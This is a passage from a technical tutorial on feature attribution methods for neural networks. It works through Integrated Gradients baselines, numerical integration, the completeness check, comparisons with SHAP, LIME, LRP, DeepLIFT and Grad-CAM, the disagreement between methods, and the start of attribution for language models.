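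Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show the same effect in Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the heat map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another color, the heat map leaves out pixels of that color instead, even if they belong to the main object. The same problem occurs in tabular data. With a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar level of 0 would contribute nothing to a patient's predicted risk, even though that level is fatal.

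A badly chosen baseline can therefore hide a fault. For the network that relied on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a baseline X-ray with the same tag in the same place would give the tag's pixels a score of zero, however much the network relied on them. A black baseline would reveal a white tag but could miss a mark in black ink.

### The usual candidates

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal. Otherwise, someone could use a picture of a microscope, altered very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions could include artifacts of that altered picture. Black images and random noise both meet the two requirements, though they note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

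Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives for images:

- The most distant image sets each pixel to whichever extreme is further from its actual value. No pixel can match the baseline, but the result is a kind of negative of the photograph and contains a lot of information about it.
- A blurred copy captures an intuitive idea of missing information. But a pixel that resembles its neighbors hardly changes when blurred, so the scores favor edges and fine texture.
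- Random noise favors no particular color. Some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance, though, and these get low scores for no good reason.

The baseline can also be the average of the training data. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, this is a uniform grey. The engineer can also use a real example from another class. This gives a direct comparison, but the scores depend on everything in that example, including its background.

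The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet images with DiffID, a benchmark that deletes and restores pixels in order of their attribution scores. IG scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image, where higher is better. These results don't establish that blurring is best in general, because the benchmark also requires a choice of what replaces a deleted pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues, who did not name a best baseline, ran deletion tests on 1,000 images and found that the blurred baseline did especially well when the tests deleted pixels by blurring them.

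### A defect, or a way of asking a question?

Some researchers see IG's dependence on the baseline as a weakness. *FRInGe* (2026) treats the choice of baseline as a recurring practical problem, since different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) says that this dependence limits the use of attribution methods in critical fields. It proposes that a baseline should be neutral for the network, and so lie on its decision boundary, whatever it looks like to people. For example, the network may well confidently assign a black image to some class, even though the image means nothing to us. This is easy to check by running the network on the baseline.

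Others think that the baseline is how the engineer says what the question is. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network on climate simulations. It reads a map of one year's temperatures and predicts the global average with natural fluctuations removed. For a simulated map of 2022 it predicted 15.4°C, and they explained this one prediction against four baselines:

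| Baseline map | Output at baseline | Sum of scores | Where the network found its evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4 | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

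The first row explains why the Earth isn't at freezing point, and the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. Neither map is wrong, because the Himalayas matter a great deal to the second question and not much to the first. Mamalakis and colleagues also computed a version of the Shapley value and got almost identical maps whenever both methods used the same baseline. Someone who compared the two methods using different baselines would have mistaken the effect of the baselines for a difference between the methods.

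Merrick and Taly (2019) take the same view in *The Explanation Game* (Taly also co-invented IG). To explain why software graded an essay B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. They used Shapley values to test this on a loan-default model that had rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total difference of 0.23 in the model's output. An engineer using the first comparison would have thought that these features played no part in the rejection.

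The two camps disagree most about classifiers. Mamalakis and colleagues think that a classifier needs only one baseline, containing no information, because the classes already supply the alternatives. Merrick and Taly's example of the rejected borrower suggests otherwise, since the answer changed with the comparison group. Their approach works well if the engineer has a specific comparison in mind. But a question like "why did the network classify this image as a husky?" doesn't determine whether the baseline should be black, grey or a blur, and the scores still depend on which one the engineer picks. In that case it makes sense to try several baselines and trust only the findings that don't change with the baseline.

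### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of picking one baseline, the engineer can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this method Expected Gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

E stands for the average over baselines x′ drawn at random, usually from the training data, and over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To estimate it, one draws a training example and a position, computes the gradient at that position on the line between the example and the input, multiplies it by the input minus the example, and averages the results over many draws. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over all the baselines.

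Suppose half the baselines in the two-pixel model are black and half are white. The black pixel x₁ scores 0 against black and −3 against white. Expected Gradients averages these scores to −1.5, so the pixel no longer appears irrelevant. Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 benchmark measures using synthetic data, and Expected Gradients did better on 17, usually by only a few percent.

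Averaging can also hide a feature's effect, because positive and negative scores cancel. If x₁ were mid-grey (0.5), it would score +1.5 against black and −1.5 against white, which average to zero. Merrick and Taly found this in a model of bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3, but it had the largest score of any feature in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. They recommend looking at the spread of the scores as well as the mean, and grouping baselines that give similar explanations.

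Drawing baselines at random also introduces sampling error. With N baselines, a 95 percent confidence interval for a feature's average score is the mean ± 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of its scores across the baselines. With 100 baselines, Merrick and Taly's interval for the hour-of-day feature ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients converges more slowly than IG for the same number of samples.

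### Inputs that never occur

Many common baselines look nothing like the data. In the climate example, neither the training set nor the test set contained a map of zeros. Averages can have the same problem. Higgs and colleagues warn that a physical system may never reach its average state.

Even when the baseline is a real example, IG evaluates the gradient at points between the baseline and the input, and these may be unrealistic. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. If a column of a table records a past default as 0 or 1, the path between an applicant with a default and one without passes through 0.4 of a default. Sarpong and Commey point out that training doesn't constrain the gradients at points outside the data, so they can be almost anything.

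The resulting scores are still a correct account of the function F along that line, and completeness still holds. The trouble is that an engineer usually cares about how the model treats real inputs, and part of the score may come from behavior that no user will ever see. Averaging over real examples doesn't remove this problem, since each line still passes through blends. (Some methods bend the path to stay closer to the data, at the cost of more choices.)

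### Turning the integral into a sum

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by taking the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

This is a right-endpoint sum, because it divides the line into m steps and uses the gradient at the end of each. One can use the midpoints instead. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the exact score is 1. The slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, and software normally sets it to 0 at x = 1.

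| Rule | Steps | Points where the slope is 1 | Estimated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right endpoints | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right endpoints | 50 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Midpoints | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Midpoints | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |

With four right endpoints, the sum uses the slope at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and only the first is on the rising part. Four midpoints give the exact answer, though partly by luck. With five midpoints, the middle one falls on the kink and the estimate is worse.

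Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5 percent, though their highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if they don't. More recently, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used 100 steps for a model that detects depression from brain recordings. Using many baselines multiplies the number of gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five, or 73,216 gradient evaluations in total.

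The number of steps needed depends on how fast the gradient changes along the line. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error, in which each step contributes half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length. It therefore places more points where the gradient changes quickly and fewer where it hardly changes.

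### What the completeness check can't tell you

If the scores don't add up, the usual cause is too few steps. If the gap stays the same as the steps increase, the cause is probably a bug in the code, such as a baseline that wasn't preprocessed the way the input was. The 5 percent rule is less reliable when the input and the baseline have nearly the same output, because even a tiny error is then a large percentage of the difference.

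Passing the check shows much less. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of all the features' contributions added together. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in that total. Here is a simple example, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1):

F = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂

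On the line, the slope is α in x₁ and 1 − α in x₂, so the exact IG scores are 1/2 and 1/2. A single right-endpoint step evaluates both slopes at α = 1 and gives scores of 1 and 0. These add up to 1, which equals F(x) − F(x′), so the check shows no error even though x₂ scores 0 instead of 1/2.

A better test is to increase the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for a related method that divides the output among pathways inside a network. It used from 8 to 512 steps, and the gap was already below 1 percent of the change in output at the low end of that range. For the vast majority of images, the top-ranked pathways at 64 steps had an overlap of over 0.9 with those at 512 steps.

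The check also doesn't test whether the baseline was a good choice, because completeness holds for every baseline. A useless method that attributed the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline to the top-left pixel would pass it too.

### Flat stretches of the path

Even an exact integral can contain a lot of noise, because it includes the part of the path where the class score is flat as well as the part where it rises. Miglani and colleagues measured how much each part contributes, using 2,500 ImageNet pictures and three standard networks. For each picture, they found the point where the score had made 90 percent of its rise, and computed IG separately before and after it. In Inception-v3, this point came on average 28 percent of the way along the path.

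By completeness, the scores from the flat part add up to 10 percent of the rise. Ignoring signs, however, their total was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the rising part in Inception-v3, and 1.8 times in the other two networks. The gradients of individual pixels stay far from zero on the flat part, but the positive and negative ones largely cancel. As a result, the full heat map looked more like the map from the flat part than the one from the rising part. More steps don't help, because they only bring the sum closer to an integral that includes this noise.

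Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the part of the path before the 90 percent point. It did somewhat better in all three networks. For Inception-v3, the result on a deletion test, which measures how well the scores rank the pixels, improved from 0.249 to 0.284, and adding slight noise to the picture changed the maps a little less. The scores add up to 90 percent of the rise instead of all of it.

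IG from the baseline to a point 28 percent of the way along the line is the ordinary IG of that point. With the grey baseline in Miglani and colleagues' example, Split IG therefore explains why the network recognizes a faded copy of the photograph. This is often close to what the engineer wants to know, but the map can miss details that only affect the network at full contrast. The cutoff also depends on the model, so Split IG may not satisfy linearity. Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and comparing the IG and Split IG maps if the flat part contributes a lot. The plot takes almost no extra computation, since IG already evaluates the network at these points.

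### Settings to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, and show that it needn't take up much space. Their example for IG gives the network and the target (the predicted class's score before the softmax), a baseline blurred over 30 pixels, and 200 steps with an error below 1 percent relative to 2,000 steps. For IG, an engineer should record at least:

- the version of the model and the target output, including whether it is a score, a probability or a difference
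- what counts as a feature, and any preprocessing of the input
- the baseline, with its blur width or random seed, or the source and number of the samples, and the model's output there
- the path, the summation rule and the number of steps
- the gap in the completeness check, and how much individual scores changed with more steps
- any processing of the scores before display. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, added up the color channels, took absolute values and capped the top 1 percent, and in such a picture a score of −3 looks the same as +3.

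## How the other attribution methods compute their scores

IG needs a baseline, a path and anything from twenty to several hundred gradient evaluations. The other attribution methods do without at least one of these. A small function shows what each of them gains and loses:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂)

Both networks from the implementation invariance example compute this function when the inputs aren't negative. The output is 0 unless x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1. Above that threshold, raising x₁ raises the output and raising x₂ lowers it. The output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5.

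### Gradients, with and without smoothing

The plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. At (3, 1) it is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. It is the right method for an engineer who wants to know how the output would respond to a slight change in the input. It fails under saturation, and its sign is easy to misread. A positive gradient on a dark pixel means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, not that the pixel supports the prediction.

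Gradient times input takes the same amount of computation and gives scores of 3 and −1 here. These add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. The method assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way back to zero, but the function is flat for the first half of that distance. In a saturated network, the scores add up to too little instead. Sundararajan and colleagues call the product a reasonable starting point. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compared it with IG on DiffID, a benchmark that deletes and restores pixels, and IG did better in all nine combinations of dataset and network tested.

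SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, and averages over many such copies:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/N) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + noiseₖ)

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input. N is usually 50, so the method takes about 50 gradient evaluations. An image network's gradient can differ a lot between two pictures that look identical, and averaging cancels much of this variation. Saturation remains a problem, though. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts only about 2 percent of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1. The score is therefore about 0.02, although x should get all the credit. More noise would put more copies below 1, but the score would then describe inputs further from the original.

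The sign of a SmoothGrad score is also the sign of a slope, and this affects its test results. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* revealed the features of a table row from the highest score to the lowest, then in reverse, and measured how much higher the predictions were in the first order. For a model of bicycle rentals, the difference was 0.82 with IG and 0.13 with SmoothGrad. For house prices and wine quality, SmoothGrad's difference was negative, so the features it ranked highest tended to lower the prediction. This happens because revealing a feature with a positive slope lowers the prediction if the feature's value is below average.

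### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Backpropagation computes a gradient by sending a signal from the output back through the layers. At each ReLU, it blocks the signal if the ReLU's output was zero during the forward pass. DeconvNet, from Zeiler and Fergus, instead blocks the signal if it is negative. Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues in 2014, blocks it in either case. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation each need a single backward pass and produce sharp images of the patterns that activate a network.

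They do this by discarding negative evidence. In the small function, the signal passed back to x₂ is −1, so both methods block it and x₂ scores zero at every input. But as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises, so x₂ does matter. Neither method would help an engineer find out what suppressed the correct class. Guided Backpropagation also did badly in later tests with randomized weights.

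Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends back shares of the output instead of slopes. It starts with the output value and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each of them contributed, then repeats this down to the input:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and Rⱼ is the share that neuron j has received. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and this version is called LRP-ε. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass.

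DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both a baseline and the input, then replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its argument. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Because the ratio covers the whole distance from baseline to input, saturation at the input doesn't erase a feature's credit, and x gets its full credit of 1 in the saturated example.

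The trouble is that ratios don't chain together the way slopes do. Take the two networks:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

In network A, the outer ReLU's argument goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and its output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio of the change in output to the change in argument is 1/2, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In network B, the inner ReLU's argument goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. The outer ReLU's argument and output both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The scores are therefore 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both networks compute the same function, but x₁'s score is a third higher in B than in A, and x₂'s is doubled.

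Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also scores the two networks differently, but whether the wiring affects its scores depends on how it treats the constant −1, which heat maps don't show. If constants receive no relevance, LRP divides network A's output of 1 in proportion to contributions of 3 and −1, which gives the features scores of 1.5 and −0.5. It divides network B's output in proportion to 2 and −1, which gives scores of 2 and −1. If the constant receives its own share, the features score 3 and −1 in both networks, and the constant scores −1.

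### Whether the wiring should matter

This dependence violates implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a defect. One could reasonably disagree, because people who debug a network often go on to repair it, and the effect of a repair depends on the wiring. If an engineer removes the outer ReLU from both networks, network A outputs −1 at (0, 0) and network B outputs 0, even though the two agreed on every input before the change. Fine-tuning and pruning also change the weights, and could easily make the two networks' outputs differ.

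I'd be wrong to call the reply empty, but it isn't much of a defense of LRP or DeepLIFT scores on input features.

If x₁ scores 1.5 in one network and 2 in another, an engineer still doesn't know which node differs. Reading the values inside the network would show which one does. An engineer can also apply IG to a hidden layer, using its activations as the features, so that the scores deliberately depend on the wiring. Even without this step, IG scores can reveal a wiring fault that affects the function, as they did in the chemistry network whose atoms received identical scores. Implementation invariance seems the safer property for explaining a particular output.

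### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2017) works on image networks with convolutional layers. The last such layer produces a stack of small maps, or channels, each of which responds to some kind of pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of channel k to get a weight αₖ, then combines the channels:

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ )

Aₖ is the channel itself. The method needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so an engineer can run it on thousands of images.

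The result shows only roughly where in the picture the evidence lies. In a standard ResNet with 224-pixel images, the last feature maps measure 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The map could highlight a whole corner of an X-ray containing a hospital's tag, and a reader couldn't tell whether the network responds to the tag or to something beside it. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. Averaging the gradient can also drop a channel from the map, because its support for the class in one place can cancel its evidence against the class in another.

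### Removing features and running the model again

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and scores it by how much the output falls. For the small function, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ scores 1. Setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, so x₂ scores −1. Occlusion needs no gradients, but it runs the model once on the original image and once for each patch, which makes 197 runs for a 224×224 image divided into 16×16 patches.

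Occlusion directly measures the effect of replacing part of the input, so its scores are hard to misinterpret. It typically fails when features are redundant. Suppose a network can recognize a dog from either ear, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1). Covering one ear changes nothing, so both ears score zero, whereas IG gives each 1/2. Covering both ears at once reveals that the network depends on them, but someone has to think of testing that combination. The output may also drop only because the covered image is unlike anything in the training data.

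LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes many features at once. For an image, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into regions, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies with random sets of regions hidden, and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to the copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are visible. Its coefficients are the scores.

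LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model, including tree ensembles that have no gradients. But the scores depend on the random copies and on how fast the weights fall off. The small function has four possible copies. With equal weights, the fit gives 1.5 and −0.5. As the weight of the copy with both features hidden falls to zero, the scores approach 1 and −1, the occlusion scores. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the neighborhood may not reach beyond a flat part of the function, so saturation can affect LIME too.

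SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, estimates Shapley values. One way is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each order takes about as many runs as there are features, so 200 orders of 100 superpixels take 20,000 runs. KernelSHAP, the version that works for any model, uses LIME's regression with a particular set of weights. For n features, a copy with s of them visible gets the weight

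(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. With seven features, a copy that shows one feature or hides one gets ten times the weight of a copy that shows three or four. (The regression must also match the output exactly when all features are visible and when none are.) If it covers every possible copy, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Seven features have 128 copies, which is easy. Twenty have more than a million, so one has to sample, and the scores become noisy.

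The Shapley scores of the small function are 1.5 and −0.5. SHAP works best on tables with a modest number of columns. It can produce misleading scores by testing combinations that never occur, such as a newborn with thirty years of work experience. The scores also depend on what value replaces a missing one.

### Where the methods coincide

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline or replacement, the methods give these scores:

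| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum (the output rose by 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, network A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, network B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| LIME | 1 to 1.5 | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| IG | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Guided Backpropagation's scores sum to 1 by accident. Some of the agreement in the table is also luck, but some methods give the same scores for whole classes of networks. Sarpong and Commey list several such results, including that LRP-ε equals gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases (the constants added at each neuron).

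LRP starts at the output, where the relevance equals the activation. When it divides the relevance of an active neuron, the neuron's activation cancels against the sum in the denominator (for negligible ε), and each neuron below receives its own activation times the gradient. Repeating this down to the input gives the input times the gradient.

IG and DeepLIFT also give the same scores if the baseline is zero and the network has no biases. Without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales every activation by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, and IG's average gradient equals the gradient at the input. DeepLIFT's ratios are 1 for active ReLUs and 0 for inactive ones, the same as the ReLUs' slopes. Since all four maps must agree on such a network, an engineer learns no more from computing all of them than from computing one. Most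 real networks have biases, and the bias of −1 in networks A and B is enough to make the methods' scores differ.

Sarpong and Commey also write that DeepLIFT converges to IG in the limit of small input increments. This is true if one splits the line from baseline to input into many short steps, applies DeepLIFT to each and adds up the scores. For network B, splitting the line once, at the midpoint (1.5, 0.5), already changes the scores from 2 and −1 to IG's 1.5 and −0.5. People normally run DeepLIFT in one step, though, so the result doesn't make an ordinary DeepLIFT map a low-compute approximation of an IG map.

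### New paths for Integrated Gradients

IG's heat maps often look speckled, and many researchers blame the straight path it integrates along. At each step, Guided IG (2021) finds the features with the smallest partial derivatives and moves only those toward their final values, leaving features with larger derivatives for later. In the Spectral IG comparison, Guided IG beat IG on ImageNet with all three networks but lost to it on pictures of pets with two of the three. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, found it worse than IG at a deletion test on all six of their main networks.

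Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so it never passes through dimmed pictures and has no trouble with black pixels. It often does very well on benchmarks. In *FRInGe*, it scored 0.758 on an insertion test with Inception-v3, against 0.647 for IG, but that test hides pixels by blurring them, which may favor a method that also blurs. In the Spectral IG comparison, Blur IG scored 0.312 on ImageNet with ResNet18, against 0.159 for IG. Blur IG started from a blurred image and IG from a black one, so some of the gain may come from the starting point rather than the path.

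Spectral IG (2026) keeps the black baseline but changes the order in which the picture appears. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and adds the strongest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture and noise. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.342, the best of the ten methods compared, and took only 16 percent longer than IG. It wasn't the best in every comparison, and in a small trial on text it approached IG's results only with settings that made its path nearly straight.

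*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* addresses a different problem with IG, whose scores change if the function has a bump anywhere on the line between baseline and input, even far from the input. Its method, Reveal-IG, averages the model's output over a cloud of random inputs and gradually shrinks the cloud around the real one, so a distant bump has less effect. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on a test that ranks pixels by positive evidence, against 0.076 for IG. KernelSHAP still did better at predicting the direction of changes on all three tabular datasets. Reveal-IG takes about seven times as long as IG on images, and its scores add up to a change in the average output over the cloud, not in the output itself.

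*FRInGe* avoids choosing a baseline by following a path from the input toward an image for which the network gives every class the same probability. It had the best average on five of six networks in a test of how well the sizes of the scores match changes in confidence. But an optimizer constructs the endpoint, which again raises the concern that a baseline may fool the network while still looking like a photograph. *FRInGe* adds smoothing to discourage this. The path may also stop before the probabilities are equal.

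Other proposals keep the straight line and change how much each part of it counts. Myana and colleagues divide the change in output at each step among the features, using positive weights that grow with the squared gradient. Their maps were about 47 times steadier under small input changes than the next-best method's, while their average lead on fidelity tests was 0.44 percent. However, the same weights can produce misleading scores. In the small function, x₁ and x₂ have equal squared gradients, so each gets +0.5, although x₂ lowers the output. If we add a third feature that the model ignores, it gets 26 percent of the credit at the recommended setting, so an engineer could end up investigating a hospital tag that the network never uses.

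*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gradient at each point on the line by the point's position, α, so that gradients near the input count most. The paper proves that this cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third, and confirms it on three toy functions. But for a linear function, the scores fall to 50 percent and the noise's standard deviation only to 58 percent, so the noise grows relative to the scores. The saturation problem also returns, with the saturated example scoring 0.25 instead of 1 at x = 2.

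None of these 2026 papers includes a test in which people diagnose a faulty model. They report gains on benchmarks or toy functions, and plain IG with a carefully chosen baseline remains a sensible default. A non-straight integration path is worth trying when speckle makes an attribution map unreadable.

### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they mostly meant different top features, different signs or a different order of features. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable.

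Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, IG, LIME and KernelSHAP. The data were COMPAS records with seven features, German credit applications with twenty, news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to a ResNet-18. Among their six measures were these:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common.
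- Rank agreement is the share that the two methods also put in the same position.
- Rank correlation compares the whole order, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed.

Rank agreement is strict. If one method orders five features a, b, c, d, e and another orders them b, c, d, e, a, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sarpong and Commey summarize the study as a median rank correlation below 0.5, but a single number is a poor summary of results that vary this much. An impossibility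 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what someone can infer from the scores. It does not make disagreement between methods unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey say it does.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with IG, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The lender's linear model shows how this can happen. For an applicant with one missed payment and an income of $50,000, the gradient ranks missed payments first, because 0.5 per missed payment is larger than 0.02 per $1,000 of income. Gradient times input ranks income first, because 50 × 0.02 = 1 is larger than 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Both rankings are correct, but the gradient measures effect per unit, while gradient times input measures contribution relative to zero. So before deciding which of two maps is wrong, an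 engineer should check that they explain the same output, against the same baseline, in the same sense of "contribution".

Practitioners rarely resolved disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7 percent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and 32 percent concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky in debugging because faults are often unexpected, so the explanation that reveals one will look wrong.

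Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule, such as picking a favorite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 people. Measuring fidelity isn't a simple solution either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that the number of available metrics leaves users unsure how to proceed.

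*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This may make reports less confusing. But once a model has been trained for agreement, agreement is no longer evidence that the explanations are right.

### Matching the method to the question

| What the engineer wants to know | Method to try first | Reason |
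| --- | --- | --- |
| Which features account for the difference between this output and a reference output? | IG | The scores add up to the difference and don't depend on the wiring. |
| The same, for a model without gradients and with few columns | KernelSHAP | It needs only outputs, and is exact if it can cover every combination. |
| Which slight change would move the output most? | Gradient, or SmoothGrad if the gradient is noisy | Both measure slopes at or near the input. |
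| Does the output depend on this particular region? | Occlusion | It makes the change and measures the result. Cover related regions together, in case one backs up another. |
| Roughly where does the network look, across thousands of images? | Grad-CAM | It costs about one backward pass per image, and coarse maps are enough to spot a pattern. |
| What argued against the correct class? | IG on the difference between the two class scores | It keeps negative scores, which Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM discard. |
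| Which part of the network needs repair? | IG on a hidden layer, plus the activations themselves | Scores on the input features don't locate a fault inside the network. |

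## Attributing the outputs of language models

IG needs features that can change gradually, and words can't. But a language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and IG can run on those. A token then has one feature per dimension of its embedding, often thousands, and its score is the sum over them:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂eᵢⱼ (e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

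Here eᵢⱼ is dimension j of token i's embedding and e′ is the baseline. Suppose the inputs of the function ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) are the two dimensions of one word's embedding. At (3, 1), the dimensions score 1.5 and −0.5, so the word scores 1. Summing preserves completeness, so the scores of all the tokens add up to the change in output.

### What stands for a missing word

The 2017 paper on IG suggested the zero vector as the baseline for text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, describe the padding token as the usual choice. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) proposes the mask token for models that have one. Chat models generally don't, and Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the end-of-sequence token instead.

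| Baseline | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero vector | Available in every model | Usually not the embedding of any token, so the model's response to it is untested |
| Padding token | A real token that stands for empty space | Models normally ignore padding, so its embedding may mean nothing to them |
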